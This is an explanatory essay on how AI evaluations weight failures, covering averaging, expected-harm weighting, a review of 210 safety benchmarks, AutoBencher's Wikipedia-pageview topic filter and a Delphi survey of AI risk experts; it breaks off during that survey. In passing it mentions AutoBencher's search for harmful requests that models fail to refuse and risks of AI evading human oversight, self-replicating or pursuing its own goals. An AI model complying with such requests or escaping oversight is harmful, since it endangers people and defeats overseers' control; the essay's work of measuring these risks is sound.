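# How AI evaluations decide which failures matter, and whose priorities they follow

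## How an evaluation decides which failures count

An AI evaluation is any systematic attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it behaves, how safe it is or how it affects the people who use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the term both to automated tests and to experiments in which researchers give a random group of people access to an AI and compare them with a group that has none. A benchmark is an automated test with a fixed set of items, usually marked by a program and with no human subjects. MMLU, a well-known benchmark of general knowledge, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. People in the industry mostly mean benchmarks when they talk about "evals".

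Safety benchmarks have the same structure, except that the items are opportunities to do harm. A typical one consists of requests that a model should refuse, such as asking how to commit fraud. The model receives each request, and its failure rate is the share it complies with.

Companies act on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those decisions concerned one danger, but people often have to compare models across many, and a single number helps them do that.

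Anyone who combines an evaluation's results into a single score has to decide how much each kind of failure adds to it, which is called the failure's importance weight. A topic left out of the evaluation has a weight of zero. Every evaluation that ends in one score has these weights, though few benchmark authors write them down.

### Where importance enters

Evaluation designers decide which failures matter at four points: when they list topics, trim the list, weight each item, and combine the items into one score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing the results. The decisions about importance fall mostly in the first and last of these stages. People tend to treat listing and trimming topics as routine preparation,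 while weights and combining rules look more like judgements about importance. Yet listing and trimming can matter more, because no later weight can bring back a topic that has no items.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) shows how lopsided a benchmark's choice of topics can be. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act names capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the Code's categories. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with the tendency to hallucinate (to present falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% with unreliable performance. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, so a model's scores on these benchmarks would not reflect whether it could do any of these things.

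Some of that gap comes from the researchers' filter. They started from 23 benchmarks that five large developers report, and excluded those with little direct bearing on safety, such as tests of coding accuracy and mathematics. They kept five and added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions. They did not include the SecureBio biosecurity test, which both OpenAI and Anthropic report. The final set mostly tested general knowledge and reasoning, so nobody would expect it to include questions about self-replication. The zero is therefore well established for these six benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about everything that developers test. Other filters use quite different criteria. For example, AutoBencher, a program that writes test questions automatically, can pick its topics by how many people view the matching Wikipedia pages.

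Evaluations usually give every test item the same weight, which assumes that all failures are equally bad. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) lists this among the field's unstated assumptions. An accuracy score counts each answer as one or zero, whatever the consequences of a mistake. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) gives the example of a vision system that misidentifies a person as an animal. This counts as one error, the same as confusing two breeds of dog, even though it is insulting. The same paper notes that if the test items also follow the pattern of the training data, equal weighting makes the score depend mostly on common cases and hardly at all on rare ones.

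Evaluations usually combine results by averaging them, which lets good results offset bad ones. A model that handles conversations about self-harm badly can recover the lost points by refusing to write scam emails. People who build country rankings have long known this problem as compensability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that the weights in an average express trade-offs, meaning how much gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. Anyone who thinks that no gain elsewhere can make up for a particular failure needs a rule other than an average.

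An evaluator can instead report only a model's score on its worst topic, or rank the models separately on each topic and merge the rankings with a voting procedure. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews the literature on the voting approach. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of merging several rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks in 2024 and found a trade-off between how diverse the tasks are and how stable the resulting ranking is. All of these rules involve judgement, and so does choosing among them.

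### An unweighted average has weights too

An evaluation that takes a plain average still decides how much each task counts, though many evaluators would say it avoids that decision. If $\theta_j$ is a model's performance on task $j$ and there are $J$ tasks, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the unweighted average as $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \theta_j$ and the weighted average as $\sum_j w_j \theta_j$. The plain average is the weighted one with every $w_j$ set to $1/J$. The OECD handbook likewise states that equal weighting in country rankings does not mean "no weights", and that weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever method people use to set them.

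The trouble gets worse when items come in groups, as they nearly always do. Suppose topic $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ items in a test, and the model fails on a share $f_k$ of them. The average over all items is then

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, f_k$$

which means that each topic's importance weight is its share of the items. Nobody picked $n_k$ as a measure of importance. It may depend on which examples were easy to collect, or on when the authors ran out of money.

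If the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* were pooled into one test and scored by a plain average, MMLU would have 59% of the weight, with 115,700 of the 194,955 questions. TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out falsehoods, would have 0.4%, with 790 questions. These benchmarks are too different to pool sensibly, but milder versions of the same imbalance are common within a single dataset. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) examined ten earlier collections of unsafe requests and found that they leaned towards fraud, sexually explicit content and social stereotypes. Those categories had nearly three times as many items as self-harm. An average over the collections therefore gives the failure rate on self-harm roughly a third of the weight of the failure rate on fraud, which would be hard to defend as a deliberate choice.

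*SORRY-Bench* deals with the imbalance by defining 44 topics and giving each the same number of items. This is an improvement because the weights are now visible and deliberate. Each topic gets 1/44 of the score, or about 2.3%, so the weight of a subject still depends on how it is divided into topics. If fraud were split into online fraud and offline fraud, each with the usual number of items, it would count for about twice as much.

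The way scores are averaged sometimes makes very little difference to the rankings. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that analyse DNA, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, and 30 of the tasks are in one category, histone modifications. Averaging over all tasks gives that category 30% of the score, while averaging within each category and then across categories gives it under 8%. The two methods still put 40 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), an early paper to observe that a plain mean "creates an implicit weighting", also found similar rankings when it combined its image tasks in several other ways.

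If one model beats another on every topic, it wins under any set of positive weights, so weights can decide the outcome only when each model is better at something. The weights may matter little in these two benchmarks because both measure ability, and a strong model is often strong at most things. But *GENEB* found that models from outside its domain were sensitive to the weighting, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model that avoids one kind of safety failure to avoid the others. A developer who trains a model to refuse more requests may well reduce one kind of failure and increase another.

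### Salience, prevalence, severity and expected harm

If someone has to choose weights, it matters what the weights are meant to represent. People use "important" to mean several different things, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

Salience is how much attention a topic receives, which is different from how important it is. Film stars are a highly salient topic because millions of people read about them, but a chatbot's mistake about a star's birthday harms nobody. Some evaluations, including AutoBencher, use "salience" to mean importance.

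Prevalence is how often a situation or harm occurs in real use. People often ask chatbots to tidy up an email, but very rarely ask what dose of a heart drug is safe for a toddler. The email request has high prevalence even though it isn't newsworthy.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs, regardless of how often it does. A wrong answer about the toddler's dose can kill a child, and it is just as severe whether the question comes up once a year or every minute.

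Expected harm brings prevalence and severity together with the failure rate. For each kind of failure, multiply how often the situation comes up ($p_k$) by how often the model fails in it ($f_k$) and by how bad the failure is ($s_k$), then add up the results:

$$H = \sum_k p_k\, f_k\, s_k$$

Suppose a million conversations include 100,000 requests about emails and 100 questions about a child's medication dose, and the model gets 2% of each wrong. That makes 2,000 bad emails and 2 bad doses. The doses contribute more expected harm if a bad dose is more than 1,000 times as bad as a bad email, and most people would readily agree that it is. They would disagree more about less extreme examples.

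Multiplying likelihood by severity is standard in risk management. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses this method to score the ways in which benchmarks themselves can mislead, with four levels of severity adapted from a US Department of Defense standard. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will similarly act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, but a lack of data makes this difficult. They find that the harms of AI-assisted crime, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but that systematic figures on their prevalence and severity remain limited. An evaluator who lacks $p_k$ and $s_k$ has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that cannot be measured directly, as pageviews stand in for importance. Equal weights are the proxy that takes the least effort.

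### Two models, several winners

The choice of weights can change the result of an evaluation. In this invented example, a company tests two models on three kinds of case. The figures are failure rates.

| | Common, minor | Occasional, moderate | Rare, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Model Y | 6% | 4% | 1% |

X does better on the two milder kinds of failure, and Y does better on the severe one. With equal weights, X's average failure rate is (2 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.67% and Y's is (6 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3.67%, so X ranks higher.

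Equal weights ignore how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose that 90% of real cases are common, 9% are occasional and 1% are rare. Weighted by exposure, X scores 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02% and Y scores 5.77%. X wins by a wider margin. The severe failures barely affect the result, adding 0.04 points to X's total and 0.01 to Y's.

Weighting by severity alone, on the view that a moderate failure is 10 times as bad as a minor one and a severe failure 100 times as bad, gives weights of 1, 10 and 100, which add up to 111. X scores (2 + 20 + 400)/111 = 3.80% and Y scores (6 + 40 + 100)/111 = 1.32%, so Y does much better on this weighting.

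Each of these leaves something out, so the sensible thing would seem to be to multiply exposure by severity, which gives expected harm. But how bad is a severe failure? Keep 1 for minor and 10 for moderate and write $s$ for severe. The three weights become 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × 10 = 0.90, and 0.01 × $s$. Then

$$H_X = 0.90 \times 2 + 0.90 \times 2 + 0.01s \times 4 = 3.6 + 0.04s$$

$$H_Y = 0.90 \times 6 + 0.90 \times 4 + 0.01s \times 1 = 9.0 + 0.01s$$

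Y does less harm when 9.0 + 0.01$s$ is smaller than 3.6 + 0.04$s$, which happens once $s$ exceeds 180.

| Weights | X | Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.67% | 3.67% | X |
| Exposure (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 2.02% | 5.77% | X |
| Severity (1 : 10 : 100) | 3.80% | 1.32% | Y |
| Exposure × severity (1, 10, $s$) | 3.6 + 0.04$s$ | 9.0 + 0.01$s$ | Y if $s$ > 180 |

So the company has to decide whether one severe failure is worse than 180 minor ones. If the minor failure is a rude reply and the severe one is effective advice on poisoning somebody, 180 is far too low and Y is the better choice. But 180 might be too high if the severe failure is the loss of a day's work and the minor one is a wrong answer about a bus timetable. More tests would make the failure rates more precise, but the company would still have to choose a value for $s$.

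The result also depends on facts, which are least certain for rare cases. With the other two weights fixed, the threshold is 1.8 divided by the share of severe cases. If the true share is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the threshold rises from 180 to 1,800. An honest mistake about prevalence can therefore change the winner even when a person's values stay the same.

A plain average can also change which model wins. Suppose the test has 100 common items, 100 occasional ones and 300 severe ones, because its designers were especially worried about severe harm. The average failure rate over all 500 items is 3.2% for X and 2.6% for Y, so Y wins on a nominally unweighted score. With 200 severe items, the two models would have tied at 3%. Judging each model by its worst topic doesn't solve the problem either. That rule favours X, whose highest failure rate is 4% against Y's 6%, but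 it treats Y's minor failures and X's severe ones as equivalent.

The standard remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the result under other reasonable weights to see whether the conclusion changes. The OECD handbook recommends it for country rankings. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which compiles test results relevant to the EU's Code of Practice, similarly shows alternative ways of combining the scores, along with missing data and known gaps in coverage. The check is reassuring for the DNA models in *GENEB*. For X and Y, running it before announcing a winner would show the company that the ranking depends on its view of severity.

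### What 210 safety benchmarks do

The best available count of how real safety benchmarks handle these issues comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues that appeared in January 2026. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, plus a preprint library, for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They then read the abstracts, removed papers that did not fit, and coded the rest in batches. New batches stopped revealing new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the work.

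This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but a less reliable way to find out how common each kind is, because a sample that has stopped turning up anything new may still be unrepresentative. The search was also broad, and the final list includes a visual quiz about the world's cuisines. One benchmark name, UNQOVER, appears twice in the results table with different codes. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative trends, which seems right. The figures below are rough, but the patterns are strong enough that a fair amount of miscoding would not change them.

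Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, such as toxic language in response to a fixed list of prompts. Some of these risks are very grave. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Another 33 benchmarks look for new forms of a risk that people already anticipate, for instance by generating fresh attacks on a model's safeguards. Five cover problems that are well understood elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety issues, and only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. The topics tested are therefore nearly always ones the developers already had in mind. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit statement of which risks they do not cover.

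Pass/fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks (79%). That number seems to include many that the coders marked as only partly pass/fail, so the strict figure would be lower. Pass/fail scoring is still the norm, and it counts every failure the same. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, reports one overall rate of successful attacks across topics as different as copyright and chemical weapons. One harm can outweigh another in such a benchmark only by having more items, so the weighting again depends on accidents of item counting. The overall rate also doesn't account for prevalence, which Yu and colleagues show can be estimated at least roughly from logs of real chatbot use.

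Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms. Most of these use an ordinal scale, which ranks harms (mild, moderate, severe) but doesn't show how far apart the levels are, so a reader can't tell whether a severe harm is meant to be twice as bad as a moderate one or 180 times as bad. For 14 of the 36, the authors justify their levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a published usage policy. For the other 22, the authors relied on their own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

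## Wikipedia pageviews as a measure of importance

Counting how many people read about a topic is one way to judge its importance without relying on anybody's opinion. Wikipedia publishes free view counts for its articles, which cover an enormous range of subjects. AutoBencher, the question-writing program mentioned earlier, can use these counts to choose what to test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Stanford, designed it to find weaknesses that existing benchmarks miss. Their paper, *AutoBencher*, appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, so the scores only illustrate how the method works.

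### How AutoBencher chooses topics

The user gives AutoBencher a broad subject such as history or economics, and the program searches for narrower topics on which language models do badly. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in most of the experiments) proposes five topics.
2. The program discards any topic that is not salient.
3. The same model writes 50 questions and answers on each remaining topic, using the relevant Wikipedia articles.
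4. A second model answers the questions without the articles.
5. The program records the second model's accuracy on each topic, and the first model uses this record to propose harder topics in the next round.

A run has eight rounds, so it covers up to 40 topics and 2,000 questions, and costs about $15. The articles in step 3 let the first model write questions it could not answer from memory. When Li and colleagues removed the articles in an economics run, the best models got every question right.

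After the last round, the program compares the topics that it has tested and picks the topic $c$ with the highest value of

$$\text{Novelty}(c) + \beta_1\,\text{Difficulty}(c) + \beta_2\,\text{Separability}(c), \quad \text{subject to } c \in S$$

where $S$ is the set of salient topics, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much difficulty and separability count relative to novelty. Difficulty is one minus the best model's accuracy, so a topic on which the best model gets 60% has a difficulty of 0.4. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean, which is large when a test spreads the models out.

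Novelty measures how badly existing benchmarks predict the results of the new test. The program fits a linear regression to predict each model's accuracy on the new topic from its accuracy on existing benchmarks, then subtracts the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies from one. MMLU puts models in nearly the same order as the older benchmark ARC, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so it has very little novelty. On average, AutoBencher's tests were 27% more novel and 22% more difficult than the human-written ones.

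Salience is a condition in the formula, so a topic outside $S$ cannot be selected, however novel or difficult it is. The other three properties are quantities that can offset one another. Li and colleagues let the user decide which topics belong in $S$. For their own knowledge questions, they counted a topic as salient if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 pageviews.

It is easy to write questions that no model can answer if nobody needs to care about the answers, so searching only for difficult and novel questions would tend to produce trivia. Requiring a minimum number of readers is an easy way to prevent that.

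### What the filter throws away

AutoBencher filters topics by pageviews before testing models on them. A discarded topic gets no questions, so it has no accuracy score and is left out of the record that guides the next proposals. AutoBencher therefore cannot show that models fail badly on a little-read topic. In effect, every topic below the pageview cutoff has an importance weight of zero. At $15 a run, testing the discarded topics too and filtering afterwards would have cost very little.

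The topics that Li and colleagues report show how much depends on where the line is.

| Topic | Wikipedia views |
|---|---|
| Economic impact of COVID-19 | 41 million |
| Late Permian extinction | 1.6 million |
| Space Race | 1.4 million |
| Secret societies | 1.2 million |
| Environmental science | 0.9 million |
| Fordism | 0.5 million |

Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, only just met the pageview threshold. On questions about it, Google's Gemini Pro, which ranked about sixth of 17 models on the existing economics tests, fell almost to the bottom, while a small open model called OpenChat-3.5 rose close to the top. This doesn't seem to be a quirk of the machine-written questions, because Gemini Pro still came fifteenth when people wrote new questions on the economics topic that AutoBencher had found. With a threshold of a million views, the program would have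 discarded both Fordism and environmental science before asking any questions about them.

The paper also does not state the period over which it counts views. An article with half a million views in one year gets about 1,370 a day, which makes it fairly well read, but over ten years the same total is only 137 a day. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which kind of article the rule was meant to keep.

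The AutoBencher paper also reports how important people considered its economics questions. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated them on a five-point scale from no importance to critical importance. They rated 41% of the questions as high or critical, compared with 29% of MMLU's economics questions. (The paper's main text reports a majority, but its table reports 41%.) The workers also put 10% of AutoBencher's questions in the lowest category, compared with 2% of MMLU's.

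AutoBencher's questions seem about as important as MMLU's, at least in economics, the only subject that the workers rated. But this is weak evidence for the pageview rule, because the workers only saw questions on topics that had already passed it. Testing whether pageviews track importance would also require ratings of questions on topics that failed. The workers' instructions defined importance by practical effects on people, which is different from readership. They gave the title of John Maynard Keynes's fourth book as an example of a question with no importance, so even a topic as popular as Keynes can easily produce a trivial question.

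The first version of the paper also applied the idea of salience to other people's benchmarks. It described many datasets from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, as novel but lacking salience. In one of these tasks, the model has to finish a famous quotation with a different ending. Few people would ever ask a chatbot to do this, but when a model fails, memorised text has overridden a plain instruction, and the failure gets worse as models grow. Somebody worried about safety could reasonably care more about that than about Fordism. Pageviews would not help decide which matters more, since a task like this has no obvious article whose views could be counted.

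### What AutoBencher did for safety

Li and colleagues also used AutoBencher to search for harmful requests that models fail to refuse. They did not use pageviews in that search, so low readership did not rule out dangerous topics. Instead, they defined salience as harmfulness, a yes-or-no label that they took from existing taxonomies of harm and had people check by hand.

For the check, at least two crowd workers rated how harmful it would be to comply with each request, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). Only requests with an average rating of 1, about 2% of the total, were removed. GPT-4o refused only about 50% of the remaining requests, compared with 83% of those in HarmBench.

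This method's weakness is that it discards severity. Workers rated requests from 1 to 5, but a request rated 1.5 and one rated 5 each counted as one harmful request in the final score. The published examples include a request for help with phishing for confidential government messages and a request for a staff workshop, modelled on the trolley problem, in which teams sacrifice a colleague's project for the good of the company. A model would lose the same number of points for complying with either.

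### How pageviews became a standard measure

Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, equated importance with readership well before AI researchers did. *Growing Wikipedia Across Languages via Recommendation* (Wulczyn, West and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at the foundation and Stanford, describes a system to help editors find articles that existed in one language but were missing in another. The system ranked the missing articles "by importance", defined as how much people would read the article if it existed.

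Since nobody can count the readers of an article that doesn't exist, the system predicted how many it would have. It used the views that the topic received in 50 other languages, the length of the existing article, the links to it, and several other clues, including an importance label from WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after a subject area. The system used these editors' judgements of importance only to improve its forecast of readership. In a trial with 12,000 editors of the French Wikipedia, recommending an article made editors 3.2 times as likely to create it.

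Readership is a sensible basis for choosing which encyclopedia articles to work on, because articles do good by being read. An article that would have a hundred times as many readers as another is probably a better use of a volunteer's time. It is much less clear that the same reasoning applies to testing an AI system, where the aim is to find failures that do damage.

AI researchers who use pageviews to measure popularity usually cite PopQA, a set of questions that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) credits PopQA with making pageviews the standard measure of how popular a person or thing is. It uses the measure in PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions that control how famous each option is. To score each option, the researchers added up its monthly views from January 2015 to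 December 2024, scaled the total to between 0 and 1, and divided by the score of the most popular option in the question. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), from the same group at the University of Innsbruck, uses the same ten years of data.

Both papers give a score of zero to anything without a Wikipedia page. This hardly matters in PopMCQ, where 99.3% of the correct answers have one, but it matters a great deal for other kinds of subject. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, looked up several thousand people, software tools, research papers and other named things, and found no article for 66% of them. A zero in such a dataset could mean that nobody is interested, or that no volunteer has written the page yet. A topic without a page would also fail AutoBencher's 500,000-view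 rule.

These later papers use pageviews more cautiously than AutoBencher does. Abdallah and Mozafari and their co-authors treat them as a measure of popularity, and Li and Shi treat them as a record of attention. None claims that a much-viewed topic is important. Their checks, some of which are quite encouraging, therefore support pageviews as a measure of fame, but don't show that an evaluator can use them to identify which failures matter.

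### What a pageview records

A pageview shows that somebody opened an article. People open articles out of curiosity, for homework, or because an actor they like has just died. The count rises with anything that makes a subject briefly interesting, and it doesn't measure what readers did with the information.

Li and Shi give the most detailed account of what this does to the data. They built NameRank, a score for how widely AI models recognise a name. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people and things, and counted a model as recognising a person or thing if it gave at least one specific, true fact that it could not have guessed from the question. They compared these scores with pageviews for those that had a Wikipedia article.

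The two measures agreed closely for celebrities, with correlations of 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes. The correlation was 0.48 for AI models, 0.20 for open-source software, 0.11 for computer science professors, and 0.05 for less prominent researchers. Pageviews therefore separate famous actors from obscure ones fairly well but do little to sort technical subjects, which include many of the topics a safety evaluator has to choose between.

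Li and Shi also used pageviews for a set of 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, and they list two problems. They counted only readers of the English Wikipedia, so an event that dominated the news in one country could look minor if few English speakers read about it. Pageviews for one subject are also often split across several articles. Wikipedia has one article about the killing of Tyre Nichols, whom Memphis police beat in 2023, and another about the protests that followed, and neither count shows the full interest in the case. A topic can therefore fall below a fixed threshold just because editors have split it in two.

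Wulczyn and colleagues took a reasonable approach to the language problem by making a separate ranking for each language. They considered using a list of 10,000 articles that every Wikipedia should have, but decided that no single list would suit every edition. They gave the example of picada, a sauce base essential to Catalan cooking. An article about it may be crucial for the Catalan and Spanish editions but of little use to the Hindi one. An evaluator could do the same for a model with users worldwide, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each language.

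Traffic to Wikipedia is also changing, perhaps partly because of AI. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that views of English articles in some scientific categories had fallen slightly since 2024. Views of "featured" articles, which editors select for quality, also fell in the German, French and Spanish editions, most sharply in Spanish. The study could not determine whether chatbots were responsible. If they were, a fixed pageview threshold would remove topics from the test because people had started asking chatbots about them instead, just as the chatbots' mistakes on those topics began to matter more.

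Automated traffic distorts the counts in the other direction. Wulczyn and colleagues excluded requests from programs that identified themselves as bots, but a program that gathered text while posing as an ordinary browser would still have counted as a reader. This would have made the pages its owner chose seem more popular with the public than they were.

Using a fixed period, as the two Innsbruck papers do, protects a study from these changes and makes it easy to repeat. But the data become outdated, and a record that stops in December 2024 has no views for anything that first appeared in 2025 or 2026.

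### The case for pageviews, and the main objection

Pageviews still have advantages over the alternatives. Abdallah and colleagues needed to compare 22 models from different companies, trained on different text, and wanted a measure that did not come from any of those models. Anyone can download pageviews and get the same numbers. They are also cheaper than a panel of experts and, unlike importance ratings from a language model, don't depend on a system that may itself be under test.

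Pageviews also make it harder to skew a test. A company that chooses its own test topics can choose ones on which its model does well, perhaps without meaning to, but it has much less control over what millions of strangers read. Somebody still has to pick the threshold, the period, the language and the article that stands for each topic. Those choices all fit in a sentence or two, so a critic can check them if the evaluator writes them down.

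Pageviews may also be a fair proxy for prevalence, because people probably ask chatbots about topics similar to those they look up on Wikipedia. None of these papers tests that. Logs of real chatbot conversations would measure prevalence more directly, but few people outside the AI companies have them. For a general knowledge test, pageviews seem a decent substitute.

The main objection is that, although pageviews don't come from any model, language models know more about popular subjects than about obscure ones, so a popularity filter keeps the topics that models know best. PopQA had already found a clear link between an entity's pageviews and how well models recall facts about it. Abdallah and colleagues measured how familiar each of 22 models was with a name by the probability it gave to the words of that name. On average, this measure had a correlation of 0.70 with pageviews. The correlation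 was 0.51 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest.

Li and Shi sorted the news events into ten groups by views in their first year. On average, 61% of models recognised an event in the least-read group, which had about 2,400 views, and 95% recognised one in the most-read group, which had over three million. In the group with about 480,000 views, close to AutoBencher's threshold, 92% did. If that threshold refers to views in a single year, it would remove nearly all the events that models often fail to recognise.

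However, a model needs only one correct fact to recognise a subject. AutoBencher found plenty of failures on subjects above its threshold. The best model got 53% right on its history questions, compared with 93% on MMLU's. Mozafari and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between popularity and ease. They used several methods of estimating difficulty to divide the questions in four datasets into an easier and a harder half, then compared how ten models did on each. When they estimated difficulty from popularity, the models did slightly worse on the supposedly easier half in three of the four datasets. Two of the datasets consist of questions that need several steps of reasoning, so it isn't surprising that popularity alone predicts little there.

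Some of the evidence on the other side is also weaker than it looks. In PopMCQ's hardest condition, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one, so the very strong tendency Abdallah and colleagues report for wrong answers to be popular ones follows from the design. The change in accuracy is better evidence. It was negligible for several of the small models, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy even rose slightly, from 44.9% to 45.5%. Accuracy fell modestly for stronger models, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

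The objection seems right about simple factual recall but overstated as a claim about all questions. A test restricted to popular topics can still find many failures, though it can't show how often a model fails on obscure topics. For plain facts, the true failure rate is probably higher than the test suggests.

### A rare hazard with few readers

The previous section described a parent asking about a toddler's dose of a heart drug. Suppose that a Wikipedia article on poisoning with that drug gets 200 views a day (all figures here are invented). That makes 73,000 views a year, so AutoBencher's rule would discard the topic if it counts views over one year. Over ten years, the article would get 730,000 views and the topic would pass. The paper doesn't specify the period, which would determine whether anyone tests the model on a potentially fatal mistake.

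If a film star's article gets six million views a year, an evaluator who used pageviews as weights, instead of as a cut-off, would give the star 82 times the weight of the poisoning. If a chatbot receives 100 times as many questions about the star as about the poisoning, this weighting is quite a good measure of prevalence, but it doesn't account for severity. The weight would be the same whether a mistake about the poisoning was twice as bad as a wrong fact about the star or a million times as bad.

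Articles on well-known dangers such as nuclear weapons or Ebola surely have enough readers to pass almost any pageview threshold. But a threshold may exclude hazards without a famous name, such as a particular drug interaction or a fault in one kind of industrial equipment. Even when a famous hazard passes, a program that writes questions from its article may well write one like "When did scientists discover Ebola?", which is of little use for judging whether a model is safe.

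Pageviews are harder to use for hazards that have not happened yet, because people mostly read about disasters after they occur. The most-viewed topic in AutoBencher's published list is the economic impact of COVID-19, with more than 25 times the views of the next topic. That article did not exist in 2018, so an evaluator ranking topics by pageviews that year would have had no sign that the economics of a pandemic would soon matter so widely.

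AutoBencher's user decides what goes into $S$, and could fix this by adding drug poisoning or pandemics by hand. But somebody would have to think of them first, and then defend the choice without view counts to support it.

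## Asking experts which harms are worst

Specialists in AI risk are an obvious group to ask about hazards that few people read about. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. The organisers define the outcomes they care about, choose a panel, ask every member the same questions and combine the answers. Some medical benchmarks use panels of physicians in a similar way.

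An ordinary survey asks experts once, so they learn nothing from each other. A meeting lets them clear up misunderstandings, but people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or confident. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is a compromise. Each expert answers alone and can give reasons. The organisers then show the panel the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and everyone can revise their answers. They usually repeat this at least once.

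Answers may move closer together over the rounds for a good reason, such as two experts discovering that they understood "loss of privacy" differently. But people may also move towards the average because they dislike being the outlier. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but people can still feel pressed to agree with the majority.

### The 272-expert study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks from AI. They recruited participants by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public self-nomination form, and approaching others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, 163 (20%) completed the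 survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance.

The final panel had 272 members. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, mentions risk managers from financial companies, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, and professors from several well-known universities. Only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company. Of the 211 who gave their region, 167 were in North America or Europe and five were in Africa or Latin America.

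The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from earlier frameworks into categories. They range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely each level of harm was by 2030. Saeri and colleagues described every level in ten areas of harm. Three of them are enough to show how the scale works:

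| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
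| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven areas were infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy.

Everyone answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

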